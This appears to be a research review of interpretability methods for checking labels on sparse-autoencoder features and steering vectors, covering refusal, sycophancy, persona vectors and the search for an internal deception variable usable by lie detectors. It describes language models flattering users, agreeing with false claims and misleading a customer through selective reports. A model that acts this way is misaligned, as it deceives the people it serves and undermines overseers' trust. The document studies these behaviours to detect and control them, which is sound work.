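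The study covered 29 features out of millions, and its results were noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They also steered while Claude was reading the question, which may have changed how Claude understood it. They reported no comparison with random directions, so we can't tell how much of any change a random disturbance of the same size would have caused. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a concurrent study, reported similar drawbacks of steering.

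### One feature at five strengths

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) criticize the usual practice of validating a label by steering one feature at one strength. They propose testing a grid of single features, groups of features and random directions, each at several strengths. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B and repeated the main tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

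The researchers first asked each model introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and practical ones about recipes and car repairs. Qwen used nouns such as "consciousness" and "existence" in 82% of its introspective answers and almost never in the practical ones. The researchers then ranked the SAE features by how much more active they were on answers with this vocabulary, and labeled the top features based on the answers that activated them most strongly.

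They labeled one of these features "AI self-disclaimer", after phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They tested it by asking Qwen eight questions like "Are you sentient?" and collecting 96 answers at each steering strength. In the table below, word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to the unsteered answers. An answer counts as intact if it has enough variety and never repeats a string of five words.

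| Steering coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Word variety | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the feature was added or subtracted, although adding it should have kept them common if the label described what the feature does. At +500, Qwen often described itself as deep in contemplation and pondering the nature of thought, but only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, and most of the others repeated themselves. The figure for +1000 is weak evidence about the label, because by then the model could no longer write a normal answer of any kind.

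A standard check for broken output would have missed most of this. It flags very short answers, the same word six times in a row, or a long run of one character, and it flagged nothing at +500. Another common check measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model. That check can rate repetitive text above a real change of style, because repetitive text is easier to predict.

The result on Gemma is cleaner. The researchers steered a feature with a similar label and collected 36 answers to introspective questions at each strength. At −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written in a collective voice ("We could say we'd go with...") rose from 6% to 100%. Word variety barely changed, and 89% of the answers were intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the collective voice as replacing the disclaimer, which is too strong, since the 61%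 of answers with a disclaimer also used the collective voice. Given the label, one would expect subtracting the feature to reduce disclaimers, but not to produce the collective voice.

The original label on the Qwen feature may also have been poor. When the researchers gave two runs of Claude the four answers on which the feature was most active, both described it as introspective reflection. Neither mentioned disclaimers, although two of the four answers opened with one. One would expect adding a feature for introspective reflection to produce something like a contemplative voice.

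It is unclear how common such cases are. Steering another Qwen feature, labeled as humans creating art, changed the output much more predictably. The share of answers containing the philosophical nouns rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 99% at +500. The researchers also checked 50 features using a rule they had fixed in advance, and the one it flagged turned out to be producing nonsense. The rule would also have missed their own Qwen example, so they don't estimate how often such cases occur.

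### Three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labeled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". When they subtracted any one of the three at a coefficient of −500, Qwen could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tire. When they subtracted all three at −500, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, as in "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". An explanation of car engines got stuck on the phrase "high-pressure, and high-pressure".

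None of the three labels gives any reason to expect damage to recipes. But subtracting three directions also moves the activation further than subtracting one. The directions have length 1, and the cosine similarities between them are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so their sum has length

$$\lVert d_1 + d_2 + d_3 \rVert = \sqrt{3 + 2\,(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

Subtracting 500 of each therefore moves the activation by about 955, nearly as far as subtracting 1000 of a single direction. For a fair comparison, the researchers looked for conditions that distorted activations equally. In the first three rows below, steering made activations 1.5 to 1.6 times as long, and their cosine similarity with the original activations was 0.64. The last row uses five other groups of three features, matched to the original group on the length of their sum.

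| What the researchers subtracted | Answers with placeholder codes | Word variety |
|---|---|---|
| The three features, 500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone, 1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.65 |
| One of 50 random directions, 1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.65 |
| Five other groups of three features, 500 each | 0 of 360 | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The difference between the three features and the random directions is large, and it holds on the soup recipe alone (4 of 12 answers against 2 of 400). The real difference is probably even larger, because three of the six cases under random directions were ordinary abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)". The difference from the philosophy feature alone is less certain, because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

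The placeholder codes are only one kind of damage. The standard check for loops and very short answers flagged 8.5% of answers under random directions, 4.2% under the three features, and between 8% and 54% under the other groups of three. Other disturbances of this size also damage Qwen's answers, so the experiment shows only that the direction affects how the model breaks down.

The evidence doesn't establish Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's conclusion that the three features are jointly necessary for filling a text with sensible content. They selected features that were much more active on introspective answers than on practical ones, so the three probably contributed little to a soup recipe in the first place. An SAE feature's activation can't fall below zero, so subtracting its direction where it is inactive changes the model's activations in a way the feature itself never does. Setting the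 features' activations to zero and changing nothing else would test whether the recipe depends on them.

On Gemma, the damage came from adding three features rather than subtracting them. Adding them broke 21 of 36 practical answers, while random directions of the same size broke 2 of 120. On Llama, subtracting three features broke 5 of 24 practical answers, subtracting one feature scaled to the same size broke 3 of 24, and random directions broke none of 120. Most of the difference between subtracting one feature and three on Llama could therefore be due to the size of the change.

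The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested three fairly small models on one kind of behavior, and hand-picked the six prompts used in most of the steering experiments. They labeled features from their own collection of answers rather than a large body of text, and no person rated whether the steered answers were coherent. Only the Llama SAE matched its model. The SAEs for Qwen and Gemma came from the base models, before the training that turns them into assistants, so they may fit the assistants' activations poorly.

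### Four explanations of an extra effect

When Anthropic steered the gender-bias feature and the age-bias score rose, at least four things could have been going on.

The label may be wrong. Perhaps the feature responds to the style of workplace training manuals, and the labeller happened to read examples about gender. Or the label may be too narrow, and the network has a broader category that covers stereotypes of every kind. The network may instead represent gender and age separately, but feed both into the same later units, such as ones that make a stereotyped answer more likely. Steering may also have produced an activation that never occurs in normal use, and the later layers responded to it arbitrarily. Anthropic warns that adding a constant could create internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model.

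Different controls test these explanations:

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Use texts on which the label and a rival label disagree | Both the firing and the steering effect follow the rival |
| Broader category | Measure activations along the direction on ordinary texts about age bias | They are high, as they are on texts about gender bias |
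| Shared later units | Steer while holding the units that normally respond to age bias at their unsteered values | The age effect disappears, although texts about age bias score low along the direction |
| Abnormal activation | Steer while keeping every later unit within its normal range | The age effect disappears |

Anthropic observes that the gender-bias feature doesn't necessarily fire in contexts related to age bias. This is evidence against the feature representing a broader category of bias, unless a separate ageism feature has absorbed those cases. The control in the table measures activations along the feature's direction to account for that possibility.

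Later units shared between behaviors are to be expected even when a label is correct. Suppose a later feature has activation u_j. If one adds a small amount c of a direction d, the later feature changes by about

$$\Delta u_j \approx c\,\nabla u_j \cdot d$$

where the gradient ∇u_j points in the direction in which u_j rises fastest. Every later feature whose gradient isn't at right angles to d will therefore move a little. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured this for 300 features in each of four models. In GPT-2, steering disturbed more later features when the steered feature's decoder direction lay close to many others (a rank correlation of 0.47). In Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor was how strongly the direction pushed the model's output tokens directly (0.46), and in Gemma 2 2B prediction worked less well.

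These predictors don't use labels, so part of the spread depends on where a direction lies rather than on its label. In Llama, the features that Duan predicted would steer cleanly disturbed about a quarter fewer later features, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to steer badly. Some of this disturbance is necessary for the intended behaviour. For example, a feature for French has to move later features for French words to make the model write French.

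Comparing against a random direction of matched size doesn't distinguish between the first three explanations. It shows only what a typical disturbance of that size does, so it can't fully exclude the fourth either. A random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction that the later layers use, while a feature's direction may point straight at units that ordinary text never activates. Grant and colleagues call these hidden pathways and show that steering through one can produce the expected behavior by a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

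In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately built such pathways to test whether researchers could detect them. They added units to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, set so that they stayed silent on every test prompt. Then they changed activations to make a model switch, for example, from "he" to "she" or from a singular verb to a plural one. By turning the added units off, they could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of those units.

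The distance between a changed activation and normal ones was a poor guide to whether an intervention worked through the model's normal computation. On the pronoun task, interventions that worked through the added units tended to leave activations closer to normal than those that worked properly. Two steering experiments that distort activations equally may therefore still differ in whether the model's normal computation produced the result.

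A better method was to rerun the model while keeping each later neuron within the range it showed in normal runs with the same answer. If the steered answer then disappeared, it had depended on abnormal activity. When the added pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, the method separated the two kinds of success well, scoring between 0.82 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version recovered some, but not all, of these cases.

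Hidden pathways may be rare in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the verb task for one type of intervention, which involved searching for a direction that produces the desired answer while excluding the directions most likely to do so legitimately. This is a much harsher test than steering with an SAE feature.

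For Qwen's disclaimer feature, the descriptions Claude wrote suggest that the label was wrong or too narrow, and the repetitive answers at +500 suggest that the activations had also left their normal range. Testing a range of lower steering strengths could help separate these explanations. A better label would account for the change if Qwen began to sound contemplative while its answers were still intact, but steering strength would be the more likely cause if the contemplative voice appeared only once the text started to repeat.

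## Refusal and sycophancy as steering vectors

"Refusal" presupposes the least of the mental terms that researchers apply to directions, so it should be the easiest to justify. Developers also train chat models to decline some requests, often in stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". "Sycophancy" covers a looser set of behaviors, from praising a bad poem to giving in when a user disputes a correct sum. Researchers have built steering vectors for both from contrast sets, and have since studied them closely enough to check detection and control separately.

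### One refusal direction, or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that in many chat models a single direction largely determines whether the model refuses. This is strong evidence for the control claim, but it leaves open whether other directions also control refusal.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that other directions also control refusal. The researchers used an optimizer to search for directions with the effects a refusal direction should have, such as making refusal more likely when more of the direction is added, rather than averaging activations over examples. They found whole regions of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Mixtures of two directions at right angles form a wedge, and mixtures of three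 or more form a cone. Every model tested had refusal cones with up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

The refusal directions in a cone could still all act through one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on one of two orthogonal refusal directions changed how far later activations lay along the other. They then imposed a stricter condition, that intervening on either direction must not change how far activations at any layer lie along the other. Several refusal directions met this condition, and in Gemma 2 2B, intervening on more of them at once had a larger effect.

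Liu and Chen's experiments showed that a search rewarding only the desired effect can find pathways the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues found that changes to a prompt's text could move activations along one of the new directions. But an optimizer wrote those changes, so it is unclear whether the model uses the direction in ordinary conversations.

Models also refuse for different reasons, such as a dangerous request, a file they cannot open, or a question that is too vague. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or vague requests. Steering with any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing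 too much. A possible explanation is that the different kinds of refusal shared a core set of SAE features. Other features were specific to one kind and shaped the style of the reply.

This looks like a general category with subcategories. The word "refusal" still fits fairly well if it refers to declining a request and not to the reason for declining.

### Judging a request harmful and declining it

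*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether the refusal direction also encodes the harmfulness of the request. In Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B, it compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the reply, which comes after some fixed markers that close the user's turn.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the informative cases are the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, and the activations for refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests. Just before the reply, the activations grouped instead by whether the model was going to accept or refuse.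 The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Steering with either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction produced them 100% of the time. Someone who counted only refusals could have given both directions the same label.

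Zhao and colleagues used a task on which the two labels predict different answers. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the model towards "Certainly", as expected if it now treated the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

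The experiment supports the label "harmfulness" better than the label "refusal". A model that answers "No" to this question isn't declining anything, yet subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly". The direction may represent negative replies in general, including refusals. If the direction also pushed a model to answer "No" when asked whether Paris is in France, "negative reply" would be a better label.

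The harmfulness representation had mixed results as a detector. Zhao and colleagues classified requests by whether their activations lay closer to the harmful or the harmless group. Among harmless requests that the models had refused, this method correctly classified 100% in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. Among harmful requests that the models had accepted, the figures were 93.9%, 59.3% and 54.6%. The researchers call an activation's position between the two groups the model's "belief" about harm. By this measure, the "belief" was wrong for more than 40% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 accepted.

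The harmfulness directions also varied with the type of risk, while the refusal directions were similar across types. This probably doesn't conflict with the other study's findings on 11 kinds of refusal, because Zhao and colleagues compared only types of harm, and the other study also found similar refusal directions for safety and content policy.

### Agreement, false agreement and praise

Templeton and colleagues labeled one feature "sycophantic praise", while other researchers have used "sycophancy" for agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether such praise and agreement are one behavior in models.

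They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only the items that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. Each prompt contained a claim by the user, such as 18 − 12 = 5. The researchers sorted replies as follows:

- Sycophantic agreement: the reply repeats the user's claim, and the claim is false.
- Genuine agreement: the reply repeats the user's claim, and the claim is true.
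- Sycophantic praise: the reply includes exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the answer is right.

The researchers built a direction for each behavior from a contrast set and measured how well it detected the behavior using the AUROC, the chance that a random example of the behavior scores higher along the direction than a random example without it (guessing would give 0.5). In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement scored only about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, because those layers mainly distinguished agreement from disagreement. Between layers 20 and 30, they scored above 0.97. The cosine similarity between the two directions fell from about 0.99 in the first ten layers to about 0.07 at layer 25, then rose somewhat. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a similarity below 0.2 throughout.

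The researchers then steered with each direction and measured all three behaviors. The table gives average changes across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in the target behavior | Largest change in another behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
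| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The evidence that praise and agreement are separate is convincing. Making the model agree with more false claims did not make it praise users more, as it should have if a single variable controlled both. Nothing in the experiment prevented praise from increasing.

The table is weaker evidence than it appears that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. If it had a single direction for agreeing with the user, adding that direction would increase agreement with false claims, but agreement with true ones could not rise any further. Subtracting it would reduce agreement with true claims, but agreement with false ones could hardly fall. The researchers added the sycophantic direction and subtracted the genuine one, so a single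 direction could have produced the same small effects on the other kind of agreement.

A harder test, using questions about popular misconceptions, avoids part of this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time and with true claims 6.2% of the time. Each direction changed its target behavior more than the other behavior, by a ratio of about 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false assumption, the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10). The two kinds of agreement therefore seem distinct, but less clearly separated than in the arithmetic problems.

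Even then, the model need not have a category of sycophantic agreement. Suppose it represents agreement with the user by a direction a of length 1, and the falsity of a reply by a direction u of length r, at right angles to a. Sycophantic agreement is then a + u and genuine agreement is a. A false reply that disagrees with the user is u, and a true reply that disagrees is 0. If the four cases are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

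$$v_{\text{sycophantic}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(a + u), \qquad v_{\text{genuine}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(a - u), \qquad \cos = \frac{1 - r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

The cosine similarity is 0.99 when r = 0.07 and 0.07 when r = 0.93. The drop the researchers measured is therefore what we would expect if early layers represented only agreement and later layers also represented whether the reply is false. Like the blue square, sycophantic agreement could be a combination that the researchers named but whose two parts the network represents separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

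### What is left of the word "sycophancy"

These results count against the category claim for the word "sycophancy". If praise and false agreement can each change without the other, the network does not process them through one shared variable, and a direction labeled "sycophancy" could represent either one or a mixture. Steering with the mixture changes both, which is why, according to Vennemeyer and colleagues, earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" without noticing the difference. A developer who measured only praise could therefore conclude that a model was no longer sycophantic while it still agreed that 18 − 12 = 5.

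The same experiments support narrower labels. The label "praises the user" passes a detection test and a control test in three models, which is stronger evidence than exists for most SAE features labeled with mental words. The word "sycophantic" in "sycophantic praise" has less support, because the experiments did not distinguish deserved praise from undeserved praise. They also did not test praise in natural conversations.

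One could object that nobody expected sycophancy to have a single mechanism. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later paper from some of the same researchers, treats open praise and quieter forms of affirmation, such as accepting a user's framing of a dispute, as expressions of one underlying tendency to flatter. It also notes that experts largely agree that undeserved praise is sycophantic but disagree about many other behaviors. The word can be useful for grouping behaviors that affect users in similar ways, even if a model produces them differently. But it is then a poor name for a direction, because it describes the effect on users rather than what happens inside the model.

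### Persona vectors and their effects on other traits

Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the construction of such vectors in 2025, under the name persona vectors. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. A strong language model receives a description of a trait, and writes instructions to show it, instructions to avoid it, and ordinary questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee.
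2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard answers that fall on the wrong side of 50.
4. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers in each group. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector.

The three traits in the original study were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented things as fact). *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the vectors predicted how training on narrow data would shift a model's personality, and that steering could control the shift.

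The procedure needs only a description of a trait to produce a vector, so it is easy to apply to any word that names one. The vector reflects how a model behaves when told to display the trait, and that behavior may cover less than the word means. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted a model's "evil" output into four kinds that the psychologist Roy Baumeister distinguished. The output was mostly cruelty for pleasure and harm as a means to an end, while harm out of wounded pride or for an ideal was rare.

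Subbiah and colleagues applied the procedure to 36 traits of writing style in two models. Vectors for a formal tone and for bullet points worked well, while those for rhyme and screenplay format were among the least effective. A vector's success on the short questions used to build it was a poor predictor of its success on emails and summaries. A claim that a persona vector controls a trait therefore needs testing on the task where people will use the vector.

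Persona vectors can also change traits other than the one in their label. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues audited a method that adds the vector while a model is being fine-tuned (trained further on new data) and removes it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training so that the model learns less of it. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught them to hallucinate, with and without a hallucination vector, then measured hallucination and the share of a standard test's harmful requests that succeeded.

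| Model | Successful harmful requests, no steering | Successful harmful requests, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector was supposed to prevent hallucination, but it changed refusals far more. Most of that change happened at steering coefficients up to 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96% for hallucination. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed nearly constant, so a developer who checked only knowledge and hallucination would have missed the change in refusals.

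The contrast set may explain this. A model that makes up an answer is complying with a question that a careful model would decline to answer, so examples of hallucination may also be examples of compliance. The vector would then partly be a direction for complying. Tang and colleagues did not test this, but they note that fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal by itself, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage. Each of their results also comes from a single training run, and they did not compare against a random vector.

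Sycophancy vectors had smaller effects on safety, and whether they improved or reduced it depended on the test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test, while compliance with unsafe prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another.

Cross-trait effects are sometimes smaller. *PERSONA* (2026) steered with a nervousness vector that had a correlation of 0.60 with a carelessness vector. Carelessness also changed, but less than nervousness did. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that steering two traits at once caused harmful interference only when steering could easily move both. It proposes thinking of persona vectors as a map of a model's behavior instead of a set of sliders.

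### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

A vector can have side effects and still change the labeled behavior in the expected direction, but Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that change it in the opposite direction. They used a contrast set to build a vector for each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these vectors were very good at distinguishing texts with a concept from texts without it, yet adding them made the model express the concept less, and subtracting them made it express the concept more.

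Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, across five concepts that included corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopia (preferring short-term rewards). They counted a vector as inverted if it detected the concept well but had a substantial opposite effect on behavior when averaged over many questions. Behavior also had to keep moving in that opposite direction as the steering coefficient grew, within the range where the text stayed normal.

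This could happen if some attention heads respond to a concept by counteracting it, just as a running air conditioner is a sign of hot weather but cools the room. Torop and colleagues don't establish this mechanism, but they found a related pattern in the later heads that also detect the concept. Adding an ordinary vector shifted those heads' outputs as if the concept were present, whereas adding an inverted one shifted them as if it were absent. They used this pattern to decide, without generating any text, which vectors to reverse. Reversing them improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. That method chooses which heads to steer by how well they detect the concept, so it had been steering some of them the wrong way.

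On average, how well a vector detects a behavior still helps predict how well it steers that behavior. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when examples with and without a behavior were better separated along the vector. The study steered whole-layer activations, which combine the output of many heads, so a few inverted heads might not show up in its results. The average trend also does not guarantee that any particular vector will steer reliably.

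### The circuit that carries steering and the one the model uses

A model may not use a vector when nobody is steering, even if steering with that vector changes its behavior as expected. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) examined this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They looked for two circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that are responsible for some effect. The circuit before the vector produces an activation's component along it, and the circuit after the vector carries the effect of steering to the output.

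For refusal, both circuits were small. After the researchers removed the component, 699 of 260,956 connections were enough to rebuild about 99% of it. In another test, they disabled 3,000 connections leading to the refusal direction, and the model's tendency to refuse fell sharply. Restoring only the component along that direction recovered 94% of the loss. The direction therefore accounts for almost everything these connections contributed, although the researchers caution that this doesn't show that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

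Sycophancy resembled refusal after the steering vector but was very different before it. Steering lowered the model's average sycophancy score, as judged by another language model, from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100. When steering could act through only 2,998 connections, about 4% of those available, the score was 39.4. Blocking those connections left the score at 80.0. On their own, these results might suggest that the connections are the sycophancy circuit.

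The researchers then tested the model without steering, instructing it either to be sycophantic or to do the opposite. They measured how much more it preferred sycophantic answers under the first instruction, then replaced parts of its activations with values recorded under the second. Replacing only the component along the sycophancy vector removed 29.7% of the difference, replacing everything else removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%. Most of what made the model sycophantic therefore lay outside the vector. The circuit for this unsteered behavior was also much broader. With 9,776 connections kept and the rest disturbed, the model's sycophancy score was only 27, compared with 82 normally, and it needed about 100,000 connections to recover most of its normal score.

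The circuit sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers measured different effects over different parts of the network. They also studied only one model. The "natural" flattery came from a model that was told to flatter, and one that flatters without instructions might use yet another circuit. But the main result doesn't depend on exact sizes. A small circuit can carry a steering vector's effect even though the vector accounts for less than a third of the behavior it is named after.

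### Reading a direction and pushing along it

A vector that steers sycophancy well could therefore be poor at detecting it. The inverted vectors show that a vector can also detect a behavior well but make it worse when a developer adds or subtracts the vector with the obvious sign.

It would be a particular mistake to use a vector to check on its own steering. Subtracting c times v from an activation always lowers its reading along v:

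$$v \cdot (h - c\,v) = v \cdot h - c\,\lVert v \rVert^2$$

The reading falls by the same amount whether the reply becomes less sycophantic, stays the same or gets worse. If the vector were inverted, a developer would see the sycophancy reading drop while the model flattered its users more. To test control, they would have to read the replies and check for changes in behaviors the label doesn't cover, such as refusal. To test detection, they would need unsteered conversations in which people have marked praise and false agreement separately, including some with only one of the two.

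## Deception and the search for a matching internal variable

Some directions inside a network largely control refusal, and the label "refusal" fits them fairly well. People building lie detectors would like to find a similar variable for deception, one that is high when the model deceives and low when it doesn't. In 2025, some interpretability researchers argued that such a variable may not exist.

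The argument distinguishes two ways of describing a system. An intentional description uses terms from folk psychology, such as beliefs and desires, while an algorithmic description gives the steps that produce the behavior. Strategic deception needs an intentional description because it involves a belief about what someone else thinks and an aim to cause or maintain a false belief in that person. An SAE feature is part of an algorithmic description. Both descriptions can be true of the same model, but a word in the intentional description doesn't have to match a single item in the algorithmic one. For example, a company can be slow to pay its suppliers without having a department for slow payment.

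A mental state might match one variable, or it might consist of simpler states. Suppose the car dealer's chatbot represents that a car has had an accident, represents that the customer doesn't know this, and favors replies that keep the customer ignorant. Each of these could have its own direction without anything in the network representing all three together. Monitoring just one of them would cause false alarms, since a teacher setting an exam also knows things that the students don't.

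A network might also have several mechanisms that do the same job, or use different ones depending on how a user words a question. A detector built on one mechanism would then miss the others, and removing that mechanism might change little.

The hardest case is a state with no compact counterpart in the model. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbors, a pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the board. The glider isn't any single cell and isn't written into the rules, but it is easy to describe. Other behavior may have no description much shorter than the whole computation. If deception is like that, looking for its feature could be what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like that of a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

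### What a chess program knows

A system can act on something it doesn't store anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit representation. For example, suppose a chess program is choosing between two moves. After move A, the opponent's two possible replies leave the program with a score of 1 or 3. After move B, they leave it with 9 or −5. A good opponent picks the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth 1 and B is worth −5, and the program plays A.

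A strong program such as AlphaZero searches through far more positions than this. Its initial evaluation of the board may even favor B, so someone who examined only that evaluation would predict the wrong move. We would still say that the program knew A was better. When the search ends, the program has a number for each move, but those numbers record only its conclusion, and the reasons for it are spread over all the positions the program examined.

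When a language model misleads a customer, anyone can read the words it outputs, but there may be no variable earlier in the computation that represents misleading the customer. For example, the model may have learned to avoid alarming words in sales conversations and, separately, to answer a slightly different question when the direct answer would disappoint. Together, these two habits could repeatedly mislead customers.

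Deception may have no matching internal variable, but this has not been shown. The chess program proves only that a system can know something without a variable that matches it, and language models probably don't contain a literal tree search. Critics add that a network must implement deception somehow, and that tracing it to half of the network would already be progress. Proponents of the argument accept that some mental states may have simple internal counterparts, but they object to safety plans that assume every important state has one.

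### Four things a "deception" label may track

Even if a "deception" feature does match a single variable, the variable could concern any of four things: text about deceit, a role played in fiction, a false statement, or a plan to mislead. Templeton and colleagues' warning about confusing knowledge of lies with lying covers only part of this. The four often occur together, as when a villain in a novel lies to an heiress to get her money. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which only one is present:

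| Reply from the model | Text about deceit | Fictional role | False statement | Plan to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary of a fraud trial | Yes | No | No | No |
| A baker in a user's story correctly explains how dough rises | No | Yes | No | No |
| A wrong date that the model gives whoever asks | No | No | Yes | No |
| A true but selective report, chosen to hide a fault from a buyer | No | No | No | Yes |

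A feature for strategic deception should fire on replies like the last one but not on the rest. It should also fire when the plan involves a false statement. This test is simple to run with many examples of each kind, but it is hard to decide which examples belong in the two columns on the right.

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model treats as true, and a prompt can change that. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that some prompts meant to induce lying seem to alter the model's beliefs instead. So a model may contradict what it said in another conversation and be sincere both times.

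Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Every run had produced the same text up to that question, so the models could not have made different choices beforehand. When the prompt itself stated the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When the prompt did not state a choice, it would be wrong to treat a changed answer as a lie, because there was no earlier choice.

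A model can also make a false statement by chance, because it usually draws each word at random according to its probabilities and can write a false answer even when the true one was more probable. Shkolnikov showed the models a log of equipment warnings and asked a yes-or-no question about it. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false, and some came from models that had given the true answer a higher probability. A label based on the model's probabilities before the draw would avoid this error.

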